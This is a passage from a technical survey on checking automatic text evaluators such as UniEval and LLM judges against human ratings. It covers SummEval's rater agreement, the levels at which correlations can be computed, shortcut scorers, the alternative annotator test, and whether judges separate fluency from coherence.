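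The wording of a yes/no question can affect a judge's answer. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that asks the same question in both directions, such as whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge should reverse its answer. CheckEval keeps only questions for which "yes" means better, so a judge that tends to answer "yes" would give inflated scores, and the list has no reversed questions to reveal this. Other lists mix questions for which "yes" is good with questions for which it is bad. *Agents of Diffusion* (2026) judges generated data with seven yes/no questions, including whether the text is fluent and grammatical and whether it contains unsafe or biased language. Counting the "yes" answers would therefore reward unsafe text.

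### Training one evaluator for many qualities

Some researchers still train evaluators, but more broadly. X-Eval, which uses UniEval's formula, learns from existing human ratings of 27 qualities instead of synthetic negatives. It is trained on several kinds of task built from these ratings, including scoring a text, choosing the better of two and answering yes/no questions. To score one quality, X-Eval first evaluates related ones and adds the results to its input. This should help when the qualities depend on each other, but it could also let a fluency score influence a coherence score. Since X-Eval does only about as well as UniEval on SummEval, its main advantage is the wider range of qualities.

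UFEval, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, extends the idea to images. Its training dataset, FRABench, contains pairs of outputs, with labels from people and GPT-4o showing which is better on a given quality. The dataset covers 112 qualities of text, images and combinations of the two. Training on so many qualities is meant to let the evaluator judge ones it has never seen, which UniEval often failed to do.

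Researchers can also train a small model to predict a large model's ratings. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate about 564,000 texts in 107 languages. They used most of these ratings to train OmniScore, a family of evaluators with fewer than a billion parameters each, and tested the evaluators on 8,617 human-rated texts in six languages. OmniScore gives the same text the same score every time and covers far more languages than UniEval.

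OmniScore cannot replace UniEval for scoring fluency and coherence separately, because it scores informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Clarity combines fluency, structure and concision, and coherence is part of plausibility. The small models can also inherit quirks in GPT-4.1's scoring. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 out of 5 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24. These are different summaries, but they come from the same collection of BBC news. The averages for clarity were much closer, at 4.31 and 4.15.

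### A small fixed model or a prompted one

UniEval used to be clearly cheaper to run than prompted language models, but cheaper models have narrowed the difference. Running CheckEval on SummEval's 1,600 summaries cost Lee and colleagues about $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini, $22 with GPT-4o and $66 with GPT-4 Turbo. At the same rates, a million summaries of that length would cost about $800, $14,000 and $41,000. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.49, roughly the same as UniEval. UniEval runs on the user's own hardware without a fee per text, which still matters for very large collections or confidential documents.

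Repeatability remains a strong argument for a small trained model. UniEval computes its score directly from two probabilities, so the same input gives practically the same score each time. Setting a judge's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token at each step, does not guarantee repeatable scores. When Kim and colleagues repeated the prompt at that setting, 22% of gpt-oss-120B's SummEval ratings changed. Averaging repeated ratings helps but multiplies the computation. *EmbGen* (2026) ran its GPT-5 judge ten times on every answer at temperature 0 and reported the average.

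Changing the model version can affect results more than random variation does. In Lee and colleagues' tests, G-Eval averaged 0.51 with GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.32 with the newer GPT-4o, using the same prompt. Someone who switched models mid-project could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the texts. Open-weight judges such as Gemma and Qwen avoid this problem because users can keep a copy of the exact version, as they can with UniEval.

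UniEval returns only a number, whereas a prompted judge can also point out a faulty sentence, and a checklist shows which question the text failed. These reasons are useful for revision, but they don't prove how the judge arrived at its rating, particularly when it writes the explanation afterwards. Judges' ratings also reflect preferences that have little to do with fluency or coherence, such as for longer answers and for text written by language models.

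By 2026, prompted judges are the usual choice for open-ended text, often with a scale or checklist written for the task. *EmbGen*'s judge, for example, rates answers as strong, adequate or weak. G-Eval has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. UniEval is still useful as a fixed baseline, and Cho and colleagues include it as one of the baselines for BinEval.

Using UniEval to rank current systems is riskier. *UniSumEval* (2024) compares summarisers ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo on nine kinds of text, including news, science fiction and meetings. On faithfulness, which corresponds to UniEval's consistency dimension, UniEval's ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the human ranking for eight of the nine kinds of text, while G-Eval's correlated positively for all nine. The results might differ for fluency and coherence, but anyone using UniEval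 on newer output should first compare its scores with some human ratings of that output.

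## How scores are checked against human raters

UniEval's rho of 0.575 for coherence measures its agreement with a small group of people who rated news summaries for SummEval. How informative this correlation is depends on how reliable their ratings are and which summaries the calculation compares with each other.

### The ratings in SummEval and Topical-Chat

Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 news articles at random and collected summaries of each from 16 systems, though their table of average ratings lists 17 and some later studies use all 17. Five crowd workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on the four dimensions. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it. Raters saw the article with five summaries at a time, always including the reference summary so that every group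 had one in common.

Agreement was mediocre at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then did a second round in which they could see each other's scores. An expert had to reconsider any score that was more than two points from a colleague's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If scores were that far apart without a clear outlier, all three experts reconsidered theirs. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the increase must come from correcting mistakes, but some may come from experts moving towards scores they had just seen, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.71 therefore doesn't measure how well three people agree when they work independently. After the second round, the experts still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

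Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores per summary and found a correlation close to 0 between the experts and the crowd workers. The experts gave one summary full marks on every dimension, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. For the summary containing "camera camera camera", the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave 2.8 and 3.2, seemingly treating the repeated word as a factual error. The crowd's scores also tended to be similar across all four dimensions. Later studies generally use the expert ratings, which seems right, but "agreement with human judgement" on SummEval then means agreement with three particular people.

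Fluency scores are also hard to check because almost all the summaries are fluent. Of the 17 system averages, 15 are above 4.4 and 13 lie between 4.74 and 4.94. If one expert changes one score by a point, that summary's average moves by 0.33, which is more than the range of those 13 system averages. The two lowest systems average 3.65 and 3.97, and a fluency correlation depends heavily on whether the evaluator scores their summaries lower. Coherence averages are more spread out, from 2.28 to 4.18, so the systems are much easier to rank on coherence.

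Newer summaries have not proved easier to rate. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, collected ratings of summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro in eight languages. When raters used SummEval's four dimensions, agreement was close to 0, apparently because they couldn't tell the dimensions apart. The researchers cut the list to coherence and completeness. Because the scores also clustered too closely, they damaged a third of the summaries, for example by reordering sentences or replacing verbs with their dictionary forms. After these changes, the average alpha was 0.47 for completeness and 0.40 for coherence, which ranged from 0.32 in Arabic and Turkish to 0.71 in Hebrew. These figures probably overstate agreement on ordinary summaries, since damaged text is easier to agree on. "Coherence" in this study also covers grammaticality and readability, which is close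 to SummEval's fluency.

Topical-Chat is smaller than SummEval, with 360 replies to 60 conversations. Raters judged each reply on five qualities, including whether it maintained the context, which Zhong and colleagues call coherence. UniEval's rho of 0.613 for coherence would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.68 if all 360 replies were independent. Replies to the same conversation are not, so the true interval is probably wider.

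The choice of coefficient also matters on this dataset. USR's groundedness scores have a correlation with the human ratings of 0.447 by Spearman's rho but only 0.222 by Pearson's r. UniEval's correlation is higher than USR's by 0.128 using Spearman's rho and by 0.314 using Pearson's r.

### Four correlations from one table

SummEval's scores form a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each article. A correlation can use this grid in four ways:

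| Level | What the calculation compares | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The systems' average scores | |
| Per-document | Different systems' summaries of one article, averaged over the articles | Input-level, pairwise |
| Pooled | Every summary with every other | Global, summary-level |
| Within-system | One system's summaries of different articles, averaged over the systems | Item-level, intra-system |

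The four can disagree completely. In this invented example, three systems each summarise three articles. Each cell gives the human rating, then the evaluator's score.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 / 0.82 | 4.2 / 0.85 | 3.5 / 0.88 | 4.2 / 0.85 |
| B | 4.4 / 0.61 | 3.9 / 0.64 | 3.7 / 0.67 | 4.0 / 0.64 |
| C | 3.3 / 0.30 | 2.8 / 0.33 | 2.3 / 0.36 | 2.8 / 0.33 |

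People and the evaluator both rank the systems in the order A, B, C, so the system-level tau is 1. Their rankings also match on articles 1 and 2, giving a tau of 1 for each. On article 3, people prefer B's summary to A's, but the evaluator scores A's higher. The two rankings therefore agree on two pairs and disagree on one, giving a tau of 1/3. The per-document tau is the average of 1, 1 and 1/3, or about 0.78.

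The nine summaries make 36 pairs. The evaluator orders 23 of them as people do and 13 the opposite way, so the pooled tau is (23 − 13)/36 = 0.28. Within each system, the human ratings fall from article 1 to article 3 while the evaluator's scores rise, so the within-system tau is −1. The evaluator therefore gives its highest score within each system to the summary people rated lowest, even though it correctly identifies the best system.

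A researcher who wants to know which of several systems is better needs the system-level figure. Someone choosing among several candidate summaries of one article needs the per-document figure, preferably for candidates of similar quality. Someone who wants to remove a single system's weakest outputs needs the within-system figure. That figure is also imperfect, because each pair it compares involves two different articles, and one may be easier to summarise.

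### Counting capital letters

Steen and Markert tested how well an evaluator could match SummEval's coherence ratings without measuring coherence. Their first evaluator counted the capital letters in each summary. Only three of the 17 systems produce any: BART, one version of Pegasus and GPT-2. These happen to be fairly good systems. Pairing each of them with each of the other 14 makes 42 pairs, and in 36 of those the system with capitals has the higher average coherence rating.

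Counting capital letters reached a system-level tau of 0.42. The best metric in the original SummEval study, CHRF, which compares short runs of characters with a reference, had reached 0.40. A second trick did even better by giving a score of 1 to the five systems built on large pretrained models and 0 to the rest, without looking at the summaries.

Steen and Markert also built a scorer that gives every summary its system's average human rating. It knows exactly how good each system is and nothing about any individual summary. The table compares these three with several genuine evaluators and with one of the human experts. All the figures are tau:

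| Scorer | System-level | Per-document | Pooled | Within-system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Type of system | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| System's average human rating | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| GRUEN | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Shuffle classifier | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| One human expert | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

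The within-system figures for the first three rows were computed after adding a little random noise to the scores, because constant scores can't be used to rank summaries. The shuffle classifier is a language model trained to distinguish intact reference summaries from ones with their sentences in random order.

The genuine evaluators' scores fall sharply from the first column to the last, with BARTScore dropping from 0.72 to 0.17. The difficulty of comparing summaries from the same system, which are closer in quality, can't alone explain the fall, because the human expert drops only from 0.91 to 0.75. Some of the evaluators' success at the system level must come from recognising good systems by features other than coherence.

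GRUEN shows how this can happen. It adds up scores for grammar, repetition and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, and it ties with BARTScore for the highest system-level figure of the three genuine evaluators in the table. Yet when Steen and Markert gave it pairs of intact and shuffled reference summaries, it scored the intact one higher only 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Its CoLA grammar classifier and repetition penalty together reach 0.71, and neither depends on sentence order.

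A correlation pooled over all the summaries in SummEval is also mostly a comparison between systems. With 17 systems and 100 articles, fewer than 6% of all pairs consist of two summaries from the same system.

UniEval's tau for coherence is 0.442. The scorer with perfect knowledge of the systems gets almost exactly the same tau per document (0.44) but a clearly lower one when pooled (0.39), and it is unclear which of the two is the right comparison. Zhong and colleagues call their correlation "summary-level", a name that Steen and Markert use for the pooled version and others use for the per-document one. BARTScore, which both studies tested, doesn't resolve the question either, because its tau for coherence in Zhong and colleagues' table (0.342) is between Steen and Markert's per-document (0.37) and pooled (0.32) figures.

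Even if the two figures are comparable, equal values wouldn't prove that UniEval only distinguishes between systems, because an evaluator that roughly tracks the quality of both systems and individual summaries could get the same value. The scorer also has an unfair advantage because its information about the systems comes from the human ratings. A within-system correlation would help to separate these explanations, but Zhong and colleagues' main results don't include one.

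### Finding an evaluator's favourite system

A low within-system correlation shows that something is wrong but not which system is responsible, so Steen and Markert use a bias matrix to identify it. For each two systems, they sort pairs of summaries, one from each system, into consistent pairs, where the system with the higher average human rating wrote the better summary, and inverted pairs, where the other system did.

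Suppose there are 100 pairs, 80 consistent and 20 inverted, and the evaluator orders 76 of the consistent pairs correctly but only 4 of the inverted ones. Each group gets a score from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right):

score = (2 × correct pairs − all pairs) ÷ all pairs

The consistent pairs score (152 − 80)/80 = 0.9 and the inverted pairs score (8 − 20)/20 = −0.6. The evaluator nearly always prefers the better system regardless of what that system wrote, even though it is right about 80 of the 100 pairs. The full matrix lists the systems from best to worst along both sides, with scores for consistent pairs above the diagonal and scores for inverted pairs below it. A system that the evaluator favours has high scores across its row and low scores down its column.

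GRUEN and BARTScore both rank BART's summaries above almost all others, even where the human raters disagree. This is easy to explain for BARTScore, which computes its scores with the BART model. GRUEN's high scores may reflect BART's better grammar. The shuffle classifier scores BART and Pegasus only slightly higher than the other systems.

### Ties, intervals and the human ceiling

Ties explain much of the success of counting capitals. Steen and Markert use a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b, which adjusts for them:

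tau-b = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ √((pairs − pairs tied by the evaluator) × (pairs − pairs tied by people))

Seventeen systems make 136 pairs. The 14 systems without capitals all score 0, so 91 of those pairs are ties and 45 are not. If the capital counts also put the other three systems in the right order, there are 39 agreements and 6 disagreements. Tau-b is then 33 ÷ √(45 × 136), or 0.42. When random noise breaks the ties, the denominator becomes 136 and the result is 0.24, close to the 0.23 that Steen and Markert got. Tau-b therefore favors a scorer that makes few distinctions, as long as most of them are right.

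Counting the share of pairs in the right order has the opposite bias. The human expert in Steen and Markert's table has a per-document tau of 0.81, which would mean that about 90% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. They report 77%, because a person who gives whole marks out of 5 often gives two summaries the same mark.

An LLM judge that gives whole numbers is at a similar disadvantage against an evaluator that produces decimals. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point out that averaging three experts' ratings gives 13 possible scores, while a judge's single rating can take only five values. They had GPT-4 Turbo and other judges rate the same texts up to ten times and averaged the results. Most correlations with human ratings rose as the averages became finer, though Kendall's tau and system-level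 correlations hardly changed. A judge's Spearman's rho may therefore improve relative to UniEval's just because researchers averaged more of the judge's ratings.

Small differences can also be accidents of which articles the dataset contains. Bootstrapping estimates the size of this effect by drawing a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and computing the correlation again. Steen and Markert did this 1,000 times for each evaluator. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval:

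| Scorer | System-level tau | Within-system tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.41 to 0.53 | −0.06 to 0.05 |
| BARTScore | 0.42 to 0.89 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Shuffle classifier | 0.30 to 0.86 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| One human expert | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 0.79 |

The system-level intervals are very wide because there are only 17 systems to rank. Random numbers can plausibly reach 0.53, so CHRF's original 0.40 is weak evidence that it measures coherence at all. Within systems, the intervals are much narrower, and the gap between the evaluators and the human expert is far too large to be due to chance.

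Two evaluators' confidence intervals can overlap even if one is reliably better, because both score the same easy and hard summaries. A permutation test compares them directly. In each shuffle, it randomly decides for every summary whether to swap the two evaluators' scores, then recomputes the difference between their correlations with human ratings. If only 30 of 1,000 shuffles produce a larger difference than the real one, the p-value is 0.03. A test like this would be needed to show whether G-Eval's lead of 0.007 over UniEval on coherence is more than chance.

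The human expert in these tables gives a rough ceiling on how well an evaluator could do. Steen and Markert chose the expert who agreed least with the other two, which should keep the ceiling low. But the ratings come from after the second round, when the experts had already seen each other's scores. This raises the ceiling, because three people working independently would probably agree less.

Human raters can also disagree with themselves. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often swapping the order of two answers changed which one was preferred. On the more complex tasks, human evaluators were inconsistent in about a third of the pairs. Those tasks involved comparing answers to users' questions. Such answers can take minutes to read, so fluency ratings are probably more consistent.

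### Which correlation to trust

Gao and colleagues tested twelve measures, one for each pairing of the four levels with Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. They applied each measure to 32 evaluators on six datasets, including SummEval and the USR dialogue ratings. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the evaluators in the same order, and changing the level affected the order more than changing the coefficient did.

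They then looked for the most dependable measure in two ways. One was to run a permutation test on every pair of evaluators and average the p-values, where a low average means that the measure separates evaluators well. The other was to split the inputs in half at random, rank the evaluators on each half and see how well the two rankings agreed, again using tau. These are the results for some of the twelve, averaged over all the datasets:

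| Measure | Average p-value | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Pearson | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Per-document, Pearson | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| Within-system, Pearson | 0.168 | 0.653 |
| System-level, Pearson | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| System-level, Kendall | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Pooled Pearson correlation performs best, and system-level Kendall's tau is close to worst. Unfortunately, Fabbri and colleagues used system-level tau for the original SummEval results. Its poor performance is consistent with the wide intervals that Steen and Markert found.

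Reliable results can still measure the wrong thing. A pooled correlation is stable partly because it uses differences between systems, which can also make a count of capital letters appear to measure coherence. Within-system correlation does worse in both of Gao and colleagues' tests, but it is the only one of the four levels that removes such shortcuts. It makes sense to report both a stable measure for comparing evaluators and a within-system one to check that the comparison is about quality.

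### Can an evaluator replace a rater?

A correlation alone doesn't show whether a model agrees with human raters closely enough to replace one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test of whether a researcher would do at least as well using the model as hiring another person. The test needs at least three human raters who have scored the same items, usually 50 to 100.

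One way to check a model's scores is to leave out one human rater at a time and see whether that rater or the model is closer to the remaining raters. Suppose three experts give a summary 5, 4 and 4 for coherence, and the model gives it 4. Without the first expert, the remaining scores are 4 and 4. The model's score matches both and the first expert's is a point away, so the model wins. Without the second expert, the remaining scores are 5 and 4. The model and the second expert both gave a 4, so they tie, and a tie counts as a win for both.

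Across all items, this gives two percentages for each expert: how often the model was at least as close as the expert, and how often the expert was at least as close as the model. The model beats an expert if a statistical test shows that the expert's percentage exceeds the model's by less than a set allowance. To pass overall, the model must beat at least half of the experts after a correction for running several tests at once.

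Because people cost more than models, the allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowd workers. With an allowance below 5 points, every model they examined failed on every dataset except one. Above 30 points, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset, with SummEval the main exception.

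With the usual allowance of 20 points, none of the six models tested on SummEval, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on the four dimensions taken together. On separate dimensions, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. People agree less about coherence, which makes each expert easier to match. When nearly all the experts give a 5, a model that scores more strictly has trouble matching them. Adding four scored examples to the prompt brought the models' scores closer to the human pattern, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro then passed overall.

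When most ratings are the same, a model can pass the test without distinguishing good summaries from bad. For consistency, 89% of SummEval's majority ratings are 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral-v3, a small model, almost always answered 5. It had the best results of the six models by Calderon and colleagues' measure, although its Pearson correlation with the human ratings was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare ratings more weight, so that the few bad summaries count as much as the many good ones. Fluency ratings are also concentrated at the top of the scale and probably need the same weighting.

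Many projects also can't have three people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a version for datasets in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, LLM judges pass in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

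### From SummEval to current text

SummEval's systems date from 2017 to 2019, but researchers still test new judges on their summaries. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, uses 700 of them to test models such as Qwen3.5-27B. A judge that does well on SummEval can separate good systems from bad ones among those built in 2017 to 2019, but it may not be able to rank the output of current models.

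Correlations should be lower when the texts are closer in quality, even if the evaluator is equally accurate. Suppose an evaluator's score is a text's true quality plus random error, and that quality and error have the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√2, or 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality halves and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. The evaluator still measures each text as accurately as before, but it is much less useful for ranking them.

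*References Matter* (2025) notes that evaluation metrics often correlate less well with human ratings when the texts are good, and reports a similar pattern for summaries by language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In Feng and colleagues' study, LLM judges' preferences were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. These results concern other evaluators, but UniEval may have the same weakness because its damaged training texts don't train it to distinguish between two good summaries.

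Incoherence is also no longer the main weakness of summaries by some recent models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models. They found GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's summaries more coherent than the human ones, but less informative and less faithful to the source. An evaluator's rank on SummEval's coherence ratings is therefore weak evidence of how useful it is for judging such summaries.

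Calderon and colleagues warn that some models used as prompted judges may have been trained on SummEval, which is public. If so, their results on SummEval would overstate how well they judge new text. Testing on several datasets helps, as *LLM-ReSum* (2026) does with 14 metrics on seven datasets from five domains, but human ratings of one's own texts are better evidence of how well a judge will work on them.

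### Checking an evaluator on new data

A useful check takes a few days and needs no special equipment:

1. **Decide what the scores are for.** Ranking systems calls for system-level results, choosing among candidates for per-document results, and filtering one system's output for within-system results.
2. **Sample the texts that the evaluator will really have to score.** Fifty articles summarised by four current systems make 200 summaries. If nearly all of them are good, add some weaker or deliberately damaged ones, but report the results for these separately.
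3. **Have three people rate every text independently.** Give them a written definition of each dimension, with examples, and try it on ten texts first. At two minutes a summary, 200 summaries take each person just under seven hours. Keep the original ratings even if the raters later discuss their disagreements.
4. **Compute agreement for each dimension.** If alpha is near 0, rewrite the definitions or merge dimensions before going any further, since no evaluator can match ratings that don't match each other. Look at the spread of the ratings as well. If nine out of ten are a 5, a correlation will depend on a handful of texts.
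5. **Run the evaluator and some trivial scorers.** Text length and perplexity are the obvious ones. Add a scorer that gives every text its system's average human rating, to see how much of a result could come from recognising systems.
6. **Calculate the correlation at the level chosen in step 1 and within systems.** State the level, the coefficient and the treatment of ties, so that others can compare their figures. With only four systems, a system-level correlation is nearly meaningless, and it is better just to list the averages.
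7. **Put an interval around each figure.** Resample whole articles with all their summaries, because summaries of one article aren't independent. To compare two evaluators, put their scores on the same scale and use a permutation test.
8. **Compare the evaluator with a person.** Leave out each rater in turn and correlate that rater's scores, and then the evaluator's, with the average of the other two. If the evaluator is to replace raters altogether, run the alternative annotator test. UniEval's scores run from 0 to 1, so convert both sets of scores to ranks first.
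9. **Read the twenty texts on which the evaluator and the raters differ most.** A shared feature, such as bullet points or one system's habits, often explains more than another coefficient would.

The result applies only to these texts and this version of the evaluator. Changing the generating model, the judge or the prompt requires repeating the check, at least on a smaller scale. The ratings from step 3 can be reused as long as the texts are still typical.

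## Whether evaluators keep fluency and coherence apart

A score can correlate with people's coherence ratings without measuring coherence, as the count of capital letters did on SummEval. A score for general quality, or even for grammar, would also correlate with them to some extent. Such a score may be enough to choose the better of two systems, but not to decide whether to fix a summary's grammar or its sentence order.

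*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows a test of whether evaluators separate different qualities from educational and psychological measurement. Different methods of scoring the same quality should agree (convergent validity), while one method's scores for different qualities should agree much less (divergent validity). In a simple version of the test, an evaluator's coherence scores should correlate better with human ratings of coherence than with human ratings of fluency or relevance. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), research on LLM judges has concentrated on convergent validity.

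### UniEval's single-dimension versions

Zhong and colleagues compared each of UniEval's four single-dimension versions with all four sets of human ratings in SummEval. The figures are rho, with the matching dimension in bold:

| Version trained for | Coherence ratings | Consistency ratings | Fluency ratings | Relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.546** | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
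| Consistency | 0.176 | **0.472** | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | **0.433** | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | **0.463** |

The coherence, consistency and fluency versions pass the test because each follows the ratings for its own dimension most closely. The consistency version, for example, reaches 0.472 on consistency but only 0.176 on coherence. If the four versions measured only general quality, their rows would be similar.

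The relevance version fails to separate relevance from coherence. Its scores match coherence ratings better than relevance ratings, and it predicts coherence almost exactly as well as the version trained for coherence. The relevance version compares the text with a reference, while the coherence version compares it with the article. But a program damaged their training examples by nearly the same rule, so the two versions may have learned much the same thing.

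Noise in the human ratings explains part of this failure, because noisier ratings lower any evaluator's correlation with them. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that SummEval's three experts agreed less on relevance (alpha 0.41) than on coherence (0.56). Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rating gives the average of three ratings a reliability of about 0.67 for relevance and 0.79 for coherence. Dividing each correlation by the square root of its reliability gives 0.56 for relevance and 0.61 for coherence. This rough correction shrinks the gap from 0.08 to about 0.05.

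On the chatbot replies of Topical-Chat, each of the four single-dimension versions correlates best with ratings of its own dimension, although the naturalness version does so narrowly, with 0.547 for naturalness and 0.528 for engagingness. Its correlation with coherence ratings is also fairly high, at 0.458, and it predicts them better than USR does. It can't be measuring coherence, though, because its input doesn't include the conversation that the reply has to fit.

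Zhong and colleagues don't report these comparisons for the combined model, which they recommend. Training one model on all the dimensions could make its scores for different dimensions more or less alike.

### Two explanations for the overlap

One explanation is that the qualities go together in the texts, since a system that garbles its sentences probably also connects them badly. UniEval's fluency version scores one sentence at a time, so its 0.324 on coherence can't come from checking how the sentences connect. The other explanation is that the evaluator doesn't separate the qualities, so its answer to a question about coherence reflects grammar, accuracy or the general impression.

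Checking how strongly fluency and coherence correlate in the evaluator's scores and in human ratings helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the human ratings correlate at 0.4, while the evaluator's scores for the same summaries correlate at 0.9. Because the summaries are the same, they alone can't explain the difference.

Xinyu Hu, Mingqi Gao and colleagues compared LLM scores with human ratings on SummEval in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* For most pairs of dimensions, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with each other much more strongly than the human ratings did. Some of its scores for one dimension also correlated better with human ratings of a different dimension than with human ratings of the same one. GPT-4 agreed better with people, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.632 against 0.515 for GPT-3.5, but it seemed to confuse the dimensions even more.

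The researchers averaged 20 GPT-3.5 ratings for each summary, which removes much of the random error, while each human score in SummEval is an average of three ratings. Random error weakens correlations, so GPT-3.5's scores on different dimensions would correlate somewhat more strongly than human scores even if it separated the dimensions as well as people do. Stronger evidence comes from changing one quality of a text and leaving the others alone.

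### Damaging one quality at a time

This invented passage has one version with grammar errors and one with its sentences in a bad order:

| Version | Text | Fluency should | Coherence should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Priya wants to rent a flat near the university. Her brother knows a landlord with two empty rooms. They will visit the rooms on Friday. | – | – |
| Wrong verb forms | Priya want to renting a flat near the university. Her brother know a landlord with two empty rooms. They will visited the rooms on Friday. | Fall | Stay the same |
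| Reordered | They will visit the rooms on Friday. Her brother knows a landlord with two empty rooms. Priya wants to rent a flat near the university. | Stay the same | Fall |

Every sentence in the reordered version is still grammatical, but "they", "the rooms" and "her" now come before the people and things they refer to. An evaluator that measures general quality would give both versions lower scores for fluency and coherence.

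Xinyu Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, each damaged in 18 ways. Simple rules produced four kinds of damage, including the reordering, and GPT-4 wrote the rest from hand-made examples. GPT-3.5 then rated every version from 1 to 5, with a separate prompt for each dimension. The originals scored around 5. These are the average falls for six kinds of damage:

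| Damage | Should lower | Fall in fluency | Fall in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb forms | Fluency | 2.43 | 0.98 |
| Swapped words | Fluency | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Misspellings | Fluency | 3.27 | 1.16 |
| Reordered sentences | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Unsuitable connecting words | Coherence | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Facts that contradict the source | Neither | 2.80 | 2.91 |

GPT-3.5's coherence score fell over six times as much for wrong verb forms as for reordered sentences, so it mostly reflects faults other than incoherence. Its fluency score did at least fall for wrong verb forms, but it fell more for false facts, even though a false statement can be good English.

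Human annotators agreed that reordering harms coherence and that wrong verb forms don't, but they checked only four texts for each kind of damage. They also had an easier task than GPT-3.5, because they saw the original and damaged versions side by side, while GPT-3.5 rated each text alone. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much better people are at noticing reordered text, but the difference in task doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 lowered its coherence score for misspellings.

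GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the others unchanged, especially when the damage involved grammar or false facts. Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text, did worst on both.

The researchers told the judge to consider only the given criterion, had it list the relevant errors before rating, asked it to check its own rating, and supplied the definitions of the other dimensions. None of these remedies made a large difference overall. The same pattern appeared when they left the criterion blank, so the judge seems to penalise grammar errors and contradictions whichever criterion it is given.

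The experiment didn't include UniEval. But when He and colleagues swapped pairs of sentences in their tests, UniEval wasn't among the evaluators that failed. Its fluency and consistency scores don't depend on sentence order, so if its overall score fell, coherence or relevance must have caused the drop. This is some evidence that UniEval is sensitive to sentence order, although its training doesn't target it. The effect could be very small, since any drop counts as a pass.

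UniEval's overall score failed a test that cuts off the end of the summary, but this result doesn't show which of the four dimension scores didn't reflect the cut.

He and colleagues check whether a score falls, but not whether the scores for other dimensions stay the same. An evaluator that lowered every score for every fault would pass all their tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge has to meet both conditions, and that its sensitivity to real changes cannot be interpreted without knowing how it reacts to irrelevant ones. For UniEval, the telegram-style summary in Zhong's repository is a single example, but an encouraging one, because only its fluency score was low, not its coherence score.

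Newer judges seem better at detecting broken coherence. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes two coherence judges that use Qwen3.5-27B, and both detected all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. Detecting this damage is easier than scoring one summary, because the damage is severe and the judges' ratings are averaged over a collection of texts. The result does not show whether the same judges would lower a coherence score for bad grammar.

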